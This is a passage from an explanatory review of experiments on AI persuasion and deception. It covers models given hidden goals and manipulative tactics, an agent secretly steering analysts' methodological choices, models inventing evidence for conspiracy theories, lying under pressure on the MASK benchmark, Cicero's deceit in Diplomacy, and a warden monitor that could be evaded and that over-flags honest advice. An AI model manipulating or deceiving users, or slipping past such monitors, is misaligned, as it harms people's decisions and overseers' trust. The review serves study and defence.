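3. Search for the items or sequences that, according to the model, will produce the desired behaviour.
4. Show them to people, and compare the results with those for items chosen some other way.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, two of them from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, published an early experiment of this kind in 2020. They used neural networks that imitate human choices to build an adversary, a program designed to push a person towards a particular behaviour. It succeeded in tasks that involved choosing between options for a reward, holding back a response, and making decisions that involve another person. In the reward task, the software fetched the reward information from a server before each choice, so the adversary could take the person's earlier choices into account (*Supplementary Information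 for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*).

Suppose an adversary wants a player to prefer the left of two buttons but has to put the same number of wins on each. It can put the right button's wins on rounds when it expects her to press the left one, so that she never collects them. She would then learn to prefer the left button even though both have the same number of wins.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, applied the loop to everyday moral dilemmas. They had 200 people each answer yes or no to 300 dilemmas, and fine-tuned BERT, a small and old language model, to predict the answers. They then adapted a copy of the model to each person. The personal copies predicted their person's answers correctly 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for the shared model. For each pair of people, the researchers picked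 dilemmas on which the two copies predicted opposite answers and put them to the pair.

The two people disagreed on 43 percent of these dilemmas, compared with 37 percent of dilemmas picked with a model without that training. When they disagreed, each person took the predicted side 77 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent. Multiplying these figures shows that both people answered as predicted on about 33 percent of the dilemmas, compared with about 18 percent.

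Deng and colleagues describe this as manipulating human behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone answered a dilemma differently because of it. The 77 percent is close to what forecasting alone would produce. If each copy is right 63.4 percent of the time, independently of the other, then among pairs who disagree, both copies will be right in 0.634² / (0.634² + 0.366²) = 75 percent of cases. The researchers found questions on which two people already differed, whereas the adversary in the reward game changed what players did.

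This kind of selection can still have consequences. Someone who sets the agenda for a meeting, or decides which posts two neighbours see about each other, could use it to make people quarrel more often without changing anyone's views.

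## Experiments on purchases, money and professional decisions

Some researchers measure which product people choose rather than how they rate it, since people can like a product without buying it. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. Participants chatted with the assistant about two products and then made a hypothetical purchase. The assistant asked what they wanted and subtly favoured one product, which differed between groups. The researchers had told it not to lie.

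The researchers estimate from the difference between the groups that about 36 percent of participants would have switched products if the assistant had favoured the other one. The assistant steered the groups towards different products, so its effect compared with a neutral assistant is probably about half as large, or 18 percentage points. Participants also rated the favoured product as 19 percent more attractive.

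Most participants (61 percent) detected the steering, although the paper's title describes it as "without detection". The assistant still influenced their choices, but less than it influenced the choices of those who didn't notice. The two groups may also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much noticing the steering reduces its influence.

Werner and colleagues argue that a chatbot can do things that a search advertisement or a ranked list can't. In a fictional conversation they wrote to illustrate this, a customer asks for a leather bag, and the assistant interests her in a slightly more expensive fabric one, then suggests a matching laptop sleeve. She declines the sleeve twice, but buys both items after hearing about a limited-time offer and a 10 percent discount.

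In such an experiment, either product may suit the customer. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a model could steer people towards options that were bad for them. Their 233 participants faced financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. Each participant talked to one of three agents. The table gives the percentage who shifted towards a harmful option.

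| Agent | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8 | 12.8 |
| Hidden goal | 62.3 | 42.3 |
| Hidden goal and explicit psychological tactics | 59.6 | 41.5 |

More than a third of people in the neutral group also moved towards the harmful financial option, so manipulation can't explain all of the 62 percent. Adding explicit tactics made no visible difference, although a study of this size could easily miss a ten-point difference.

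### Using manipulative tactics and succeeding with them

Google DeepMind published a much larger test of manipulative tactics in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India). They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups.

- The first talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
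- The second talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions. The researchers told this model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The third had no model and read cards that favoured one side.

The cards exposed the control group to some persuasion too, which is unusual, so the study measures what a conversation adds to a one-sided leaflet.

The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. In the policy experiments, participants rated a proposal and could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small additional bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, for example a fast-acting sleep aid that may leave you groggy and a gentler, slower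 one. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so only at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. To measure propensity, they looked for eight tactics:

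- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against some other group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second model searched the replies for these tactics. The researchers had checked its judgements against several thousand human ratings, but only for conversations about public policy, so they counted tactics only in those conversations.

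The model that was instructed to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies, and the other model did so in 8.8 percent. Each conversation had at least five turns. If each reply independently had these chances of containing a tactic, about 84 percent of five-reply conversations with the first model would contain at least one, compared with about 37 percent for the second. Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. The 8.8 percent comes from a model with a hidden goal, so it is weak evidence of how often Gemini manipulates people who just want help.

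The researchers assessed efficacy with two measures of belief and two of behaviour. A belief counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the model's side moved further in the model's direction. It counted as flipped if someone crossed the midpoint of the 0–100 scale to the model's side, so an opponent who moved from 10 to 45 did not count. The table summarises the comparisons that chance is unlikely to explain.

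| Subject | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Signed, or asked for an adviser | Gave up or staked money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both models beat the cards, and instructions to manipulate helped | Both models beat the cards | No clear difference | Both models beat the cards |
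| Health | The model without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards | The model with instructions to manipulate beat the other model and the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The instructions to manipulate clearly helped with only two of the twelve outcomes, so how often a model used manipulative tactics was a poor guide to how much it influenced people. The best evidence for this comes from public policy, where the first model used tactics more than three times as often but did no better on any outcome. The two outcomes the instructions helped with were in finance and health, where nobody counted the tactics.

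Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether individual tactics correlated with changes in what people believed or did. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it turned them against another group or made them doubt their surroundings. No tactic was clearly linked to what people did. These are correlations, so they don't prove that appealing to fear or guilt made the model less persuasive.

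A developer therefore can't determine whether its model can change people's minds just by counting manipulative phrases. The count still matters if, as El-Sayed and colleagues hold, manipulation wrongs a person even when it doesn't work.

The model did best in finance and worst in health, but the subjects are hard to compare because the cards differed. The health cards were written as focus-group reviews and were more persuasive than the others, which left the model less room to improve on them. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

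The researchers also found differences between countries, mostly between India and the other two. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign up or pay, even though the experiment strengthened their beliefs less often. But this analysis combined the groups in each country instead of comparing the model with that country's own cards, so Indian participants may just be more willing to sign petitions, whoever asks them. The result is a good reason to test models in India, but it doesn't show that they are more or less manipulative there.

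### Signing petitions

Google DeepMind's study used mock petitions, but in 2026 the Human Influence team at AISI, which studies what AI can get people to do, ran a test with real ones. This was the study of political action by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues mentioned at the beginning, which had 14,779 adult participants. Talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed a petition from about 21 percent to about 40 percent.

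That is one extra signature for roughly every five conversations. This would be very useful to a campaign that had people's attention, because many petitions need only a fixed number of names to get an official response. The effect can't be compared directly with the shifts in opinion described earlier, because someone may sign without changing their mind, just because the model asked and signing takes no effort.

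Supplying more facts changed opinions in this study, as it had before, but the researchers found no evidence that it led people to sign. Much of the advice on making models less persuasive, such as checking their facts, is based on experiments on opinions and may have little effect on what people sign.

### Analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

Professionals might be harder to steer than shoppers and survey participants, who usually have little at stake and no special knowledge. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. (An agent is a model that can carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code.) Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised test of this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026).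 They tested an agent made by Anthropic, which employs two of them and funded the third through a fellowship.

In one experiment, 50 analysts who specialise in working out causes and effects from data each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms and then recommend whether to expand it or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the five decisions this task involved.

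| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels, after adjusting for other differences | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
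| What to recommend | End the programme | Expand it |

Such choices can change the answer. Suppose the programme raises the harvest by 10 percent on nine small farms that produce 10 tonnes each, and lowers it by 2 percent on one large farm that produces 910 tonnes. If every farm counts equally, the average effect is a gain of 8.8 percent. If farms count by production, the small farms gain 9 tonnes and the large one loses 18.2, so the cooperative's harvest falls by about 0.9 percent. Both calculations are correct, so an analyst has to decide whether the effect on the typical farm or on the total harvest matters more.

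For each analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers put this preference in instructions hidden from the analysts. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that they also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to drop the preference if the data clearly contradicted it.

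On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86 percent of the time. Coin flips set the agent's preferences, so the analysts would have matched them 50 percent of the time if the agent had no influence. The paper also expresses this result as an effect of 72 percentage points, which is the difference between choosing an option 86 percent of the time when the agent favours it and 14 percent of the time when the agent favours the alternative.

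Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. According to KIberblick, in 77 percent of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that this is 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed, so only about 7 percent would have switched without opposition.

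The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, since the first proposal in a meeting tends to shape the rest of the discussion. The comparison is fair, but the study doesn't show whether the analysts would have followed a human colleague as readily, because none of them worked with one.

### What the analysts said afterwards

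When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences in advance.

KIberblick's headline says that experts follow the agent without noticing. The results don't quite establish that. The researchers had asked for reasons, and someone who accepts a colleague's argument will normally give the argument when asked for a reason, not the colleague's name. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether they were persuaded or just went along. What the answers do show is that a reader of the finished analysis would have had little chance of finding out where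 its reasoning came from. (How far this weakens human oversight of AI is a matter for the discussion of deployers.)

### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final decision. Its preference raised the chance that an analyst would recommend a given policy by 17 percentage points, but this was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (P = 0.069). The implied 95 percent confidence interval is roughly −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or very large. With only 50 analysts, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 26 points.

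The researchers also checked whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, which would be much more worrying than a change of method. The estimated effect was 23 points, but with a P value of 0.11 it could be due to chance.

Before reaching a recommendation, the analysts made four choices that largely determined their results. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's preferences on those choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. If this holds up, an agent could influence a conclusion without arguing for it. But the analysis was exploratory and outside the registered plan. The improvement amounts to about ten of the 50 recommendations, and a rule with four inputs can fit 50 people quite well by chance.

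The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 analysts, a third of the participants, had started, which makes it a weaker safeguard. This hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which would hold up under almost any choice of analysis. It would matter more for the 17-point result if that had narrowly passed the threshold, but it narrowly missed.

### Decisions with no wrong answer

Both options in each decision were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. The result therefore can't be explained by analysts following the agent only when it was right. But this also limits what can be concluded from the 86 percent. A busy analyst might sensibly take whichever of two reasonable methods her assistant has already prepared, and she might still object to a bad one. The study doesn't measure how often experts accept bad proposals. It also can't show whether agents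 make analyses better or worse overall, because every analyst worked with one.

Other features of the study probably increased the agent's influence. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had two years of experience or less. The researchers had also told the agent to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent might do so less insistently.

Ordinary agents do have preferences, though. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no preference, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Unlike random choices, a fixed preference doesn't average out over many analyses. Suppose 100 teams study similar programmes and would split evenly between two methods without an agent. If they all use an agent that favours the first method, and follow it as often as these analysts did, 86 of them will choose that method. Readers of the 100 studies might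 then mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner thinks users can partly achieve this themselves by giving the agent standing instructions to point out such choices and explain why an analyst might decide differently.

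### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

A model can also supply opinions while someone is writing, without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested ways to continue their sentences, and which the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts were closer to the assistant's view, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had also shifted that way.

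The posts alone would be weak evidence, because someone in a hurry may accept a suggested sentence that she doesn't believe. The survey is better evidence, because people answered it without the assistant's help.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues repeated the test on other social issues with more than 2,500 people. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice that it was biased. Suggestions that appeared during writing had more effect than similar suggestions in a fixed text, so the assistant did more than remind people of arguments for one side. Perhaps people come to believe a sentence partly because they have put it in their own post.

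The researchers warned participants about the bias either before or after they wrote, but neither warning reduced the effect. A general warning leaves people to work out which suggestions are biased while they are thinking about something else.

### A second model that warns the user

A more specific warning, given during the conversation, seems to work better. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model, the "warden", that reads a conversation between a user and an AI adviser.

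1. The adviser writes to the user.
2. The warden reads the conversation so far and either sends the user a private warning or stays silent.
3. The user replies to the adviser.

The warden can't block a message or see the adviser's private reasoning. At the end, the user makes the decision.

In a preregistered experiment, 120 people each went through four scenarios with an AI adviser, Gemini 3 Flash. In two of them, the adviser had a hidden goal that conflicted with the user's interests, and in the other two it simply helped. Half the conditions also included a warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is an older and weaker model.

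People did what the hostile adviser wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The first figure overstates how many people the adviser persuaded, because some would have hired the weaker candidate or bought the worse fund anyway. The 35-point difference is the warden's effect, measured in a randomized comparison.

| Scenario | What the hostile adviser wanted | Reduction in its success, in percentage points |
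|---|---|---|
| Investment | The user buys a fund with a high broker's fee | 45 |
| File access | The user gives a coding agent access to their whole home folder | 39 |
| Board pitch | The user presents a bold strategy that the data don't favour | 38 |
| Hiring | The user picks the weaker of two candidates | 19 (may be chance) |

Each row is based on only about 60 conversations, so the figures could easily be off by 20 points. Half of the hostile advisers also received the user's personality scores and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. This had no clear effect in any scenario, but there were too few conversations to rule out a sizable effect in either direction.

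The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the adviser had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring scenario, the warden often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment scenario, it treated an honest interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation and encouraged some users to focus on the worst case, which was itself steering. Participants trusted the warden, rating it 3.9 out of 5 on average.

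Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common hostile advisers are. If 10 in every 1,000 conversations involved one, a warden would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. The two numbers would be equal only if about a fifth of all conversations involved a hostile adviser, compared with half in the experiment.

This calculation gives every decision equal weight, which understates the warden's value. Giving a stranger's program access to your home folder may be disastrous, while the honest coding agents lost very little, because users who refused them full access usually offered particular files instead. A warden is therefore most useful for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm and caution causes little inconvenience. Reducing how readily it raises suspicion would also help.

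Wachowiak and colleagues ran another 16,212 conversations in which a model also played the user. Hostile advisers succeeded in 34.7 percent of them, and wardens reduced this to 12.3 percent. Even wardens much weaker than the adviser cut its success rate by an average of 21.2 percentage points, so a warden might not need to be as capable as the model it protects against. The simulated users gave in about half as often as the real ones. The simulations covered 14 scenarios instead of four, which may explain some of the gap, but testing only with simulated users could make a manipulative model look safer than it is.

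The hostile advisers never saw the warden's messages, so they couldn't adapt to them. An adviser that took a warden into account might avoid language that sounds like pressure and make an honest case for the option it is promoting. Claude Code persuaded the analysts this way, and a warden that looks for manipulation might find nothing to flag in those conversations.

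## Experiments in which the model is told to mislead

The most persuasive set-ups in the British opinion experiments also produced more false claims. But most political positions are neither true nor false, so those experiments can't show whether people are easier to persuade of true conclusions than false ones. To find out, researchers have told models to argue for a true conclusion with some people and a false one with others.

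Either honest or deceptive arguments could plausibly be more persuasive. Someone defending the truth has more good evidence to choose from, but someone free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The conversations might have worked only because GPT-4 was arguing for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026).

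People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. The median conversation lasted five to ten minutes, depending on the experiment. In three of the experiments, the researchers explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. A fact-checking model classed 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

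The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
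| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it, unless it had to be accurate. The newer models moved people further in both directions, perhaps partly because they wrote about twice as much. Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive when they argued for the theories, and Gemini was more persuasive when it argued against them, so arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage.

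None of the experiments had a control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found that people who chatted about something else barely changed their beliefs. The comparison between the two sides depends on that assumption. In the first experiment, random assignment shows that the two groups moved about 26 points apart, but not how much each side contributed. If people would have become 2 points more confident anyway from thinking about the theory, the effects would be 11.6 points for and 14.1 against, and the true side would have a small advantage after all.

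Large changes were also more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. The scale may explain some of this, since the average participant started at 55 and had more room to fall than to rise.

The models didn't need many false claims to be convincing. Claude raised belief the most, although its claims were false much less often than Gemini's or Grok's. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by about 11 points.

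### Trust and correction

In the first experiment, participants preferred the model that misled them. They rated its arguments stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), said it told them more they hadn't heard before, and found it less adversarial. They considered the two models about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after talking to the misleading model and by 0.37 after talking to the other. Costello and colleagues suggest the misleading model seemed friendlier because it agreed with something people already half believed.

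The second experiment had similar results, although the difference in trust could be due to chance. However, the paper reports that when all four experiments are combined, excluding conversations in which a model didn't follow its instructions, people rated the debunking model more highly. That is hard to reconcile with the separate results, so the preference for the misleading model is less certain than the changes in belief.

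People who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to sway. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference.

After the last rating, the researchers told everyone in the misled group that the AI had probably given them false information. These participants then talked to another model, which rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49 percent sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour. The participant was 99 percent sure after GPT-4o argued for this with made-up evidence, and 10 percent sure after the correction.

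These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, and the correcting model had a transcript of everything the first model had written. Someone who gets the same false story from a chatbot at home will usually get no correction. Because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled, they couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

### An instruction to be accurate

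In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its effect from 11.9 points to 4.6 when it promoted a theory, but the model remained about as effective when it argued against one.

In about 15 percent of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to come out at 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest, since 0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 is about 4.5. So slightly more than half of the reduction came from weaker arguments, and the remainder from GPT-4o not taking the side it was given. (Costello and colleagues give more of the credit to the second cause.)

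The comparison is between separate groups of people, and the third group was on average 11 years younger than the second. But arguing against the theories worked about as well on the younger group, so they weren't simply harder to persuade.

GPT-4o still raised belief a little while making mostly accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model could truthfully write that NASA lost its original tapes of the first moonwalk and leave out that copies of the broadcast survive. An instruction to be accurate doesn't rule this out unless it covers the overall conclusion as well as each claim.

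### The model that refused

The fourth experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers gave it the same instructions as Claude, Gemini and Grok, including permission to invent evidence. Those three models followed the instructions in 88 to 97 percent of conversations, but GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4 percent. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent and refused in 15.6 percent. The people it was told to make more confident in their theory became 14.0 points less confident.

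A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, although the standard safeguards on GPT-4o and the three other newer models mostly failed to stop those models from following them. Resistance protects people only from persuaders who have to use that model. Others can choose a more obedient model or remove the safeguards, as the researchers did for their first experiment. Participants' theories also included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and a model that argues against every conspiracy theory will sometimes argue against a true one.

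The researchers told Claude to promote the theories, and it did so in 97 percent of conversations. Experiments of this design measure how often a model obeys such an instruction, so they cannot show how often it would mislead people unasked.

### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

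Arguing for a theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share of people who would post in support by almost 9 percentage points, though these increases could be due to chance, and Gemini made no clear difference. If we leave out conversations in which a model didn't follow its instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect on posting as arguing for it. Costello and colleagues give a ratio of 28 for all conversations, but that mostly reflects GPT-5.2 arguing for the opposite side to the one it was assigned.

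A likely reason for the asymmetry is that people don't want to be wrong in public. Arguments against a theory made people less willing to post in support of it even when their belief in it hadn't fallen. If real posts follow the same pattern, corrections will spread more easily than the false beliefs people pick up from a chatbot. But nobody posted anything in this experiment, and a false belief can do harm even if it is never shared, for example by leading someone to refuse a vaccine.

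### Quiz questions with known answers

Deception is easier to measure when a question has a known answer, because researchers can count how many people a persuader led to the wrong one. Liu and colleagues did this in the quiz experiment mentioned earlier, which first appeared in 2025 with Schoenegger as lead author. In the main study, 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. In each chat, the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random.

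Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. The human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for, so they had a reason to lie convincingly. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right, and the table gives the percentages for the other quiz takers.

| Persuader | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |
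| Human | 78.0 | 62.4 |

Claude's misleading arguments reduced the number of correct answers people gave by about 15 in every 100 questions, and people lost the money they would have earned for those answers. Misleading arguments from humans reduced the number by about 8 in every 100. When Claude argued for the right answer, the number rose by about 12 in every 100.

Claude's lies changed slightly more answers than the truth did, but there were also more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Out of 100 answers, people working alone got about 30 wrong and 70 right. Claude corrected about 12 of the 30 (41 percent) when it told the truth and spoiled about 15 of the 70 (22 percent) when it lied. Measured by those percentages, the truth was almost twice as effective.

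The truth's advantage may come from what people already knew, though, rather than from the truth being more convincing. Suppose that everyone who doesn't know an answer guesses, and half the guesses are right. The 30 wrong answers then imply another 30 that were right by luck, which leaves 40 that people knew. If misleading arguments worked only on the guessers, Claude changed about 15 of the 30 lucky answers to wrong ones and corrected 12 of the 30 wrong answers, so the truth had no advantage among people who didn't know. That would fit the conspiracy experiments, which admitted only people who were unsure. It would also mean that knowing something about a subject protects people better than being able to recognise a bad argument.

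A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open model, and added questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3 percent for people working alone and 57.8 percent when DeepSeek argued for the wrong answer.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Claude also used more words like "absolutely" and "definitely", and people more often followed persuaders who used such words. Liu and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 1.5 points of Claude's nearly 8-point lead over the humans, but the estimate is based on correlations.

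### Whether people notice

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question, mainly because people became less likely to follow it when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had remained at least 80 percent confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent, while human persuaders saw no such drop.

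People seem to give less weight to what a chatbot says once they have caught it misleading them. But Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so they had many chances to catch it. They would have no earlier chance to catch a deceptive model that was truthful until the one question that mattered.

Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question has only the conversation to judge whether a model is being deceptive. *RogueAI* (2026) examines whether people can detect a model's deception in open-ended dialogue. It reports that earlier game-like tests typically measured how well models lie to each other and detect each other's lies. Those results are weak evidence about people.

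People may also fail to notice that they are talking to a model. In the games that Gausen described, players had a reason to keep their secret only from an AI. A model could succeed by passing for a human, or by getting players who suspected it was an AI to let the secret slip anyway. Only the first is deception, so the models' success at extracting secrets overstates how many people they fooled.

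The obvious defence against an AI posing as a human is to ask whether it is an AI. AISI built a test called RealityTest from 3,152 questions it collected from about 750 participants who were trying to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The test checks whether models admit to being an AI when asked in these ways. If a model scored well, asking would be a useful defence, but only if nobody had told the model to lie about being an AI.

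*AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes an experiment that simulated a "pig-butchering" scam, in which the scammer befriends the victim before proposing an investment. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. People may be more careful with their own savings than in a simulation, but real scammers can also spend months on a victim.

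## Tests and incidents in which models deceived without being told to

Researchers test how often a model misleads people without being told to by putting it in situations where a false statement would be useful. They then have to establish that a false statement was deception and not an error, since a chatbot that gives the wrong train time may just have the wrong information.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

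*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by asking models about the same fact with and without pressure to answer falsely. The benchmark, a standard set of test questions, has about 1,500 examples. Each is about a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 percent). The test has three steps.

1. Put the model under pressure. It gets a task that the truth would make harder, such as writing a press statement.
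2. Ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. Yes-or-no facts get two more, indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief about the fact.
3. Compare. Another model works out which value each answer commits to, and a program checks whether they match.

"Belief" here means only the answer a model gives consistently when nothing is at stake. These are the possible results for the poverty rate, with invented answers.

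| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Honest and accurate |
| 9% | 9% | Honest but mistaken |
| 11.4% | 4% | A lie |
| 9% | 11.4% | A lie that happens to be true |

In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 48 percent, GPT-4o in 45 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 percent. No model kept to the answer it gave when asked neutrally in more than 46 percent of them. Claude must therefore have dodged the question, or had no consistent belief, in at least 27 percent. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that refused to answer anything would score 100 percent.

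Models trained with more computation were more accurate on the facts (rank correlation 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The scoring method may explain part of the negative correlation, because a weak model with no consistent belief about a fact can't be caught contradicting it. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that greater capability alone will make models honest.

MASK also tests whether models lie when asked or encouraged to. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six kinds of pressure. Some only make a lie convenient, while in others someone asks the model outright for disinformation, or privately gives it the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. A model that lies when asked or encouraged to is partly just obeying. But Ren and colleagues found that no one kind of pressure accounted for a disproportionate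 share of the lies, so obedience can't explain all of them.

The automatic scoring agreed with the researchers' labels in 86 percent of a sample of 150, so a gap of a point or two between models means little. The benchmark also doesn't count omissions, so a model that praises an investment fund and leaves out the fee would pass.

### A board game and a stock trader

Before there were benchmarks for unprompted deception, the evidence consisted of single cases. In 2022 Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Meta said it had trained Cicero to be largely honest. Park and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England by sea. It then promised to protect England in those same waters, and told Germany once England believed the promise. Diplomacy players expect this kind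 of deception, so the case is weak evidence of how a shopping assistant would behave. But it shows that a developer can try to make a system honest and fail when the system also has to win.

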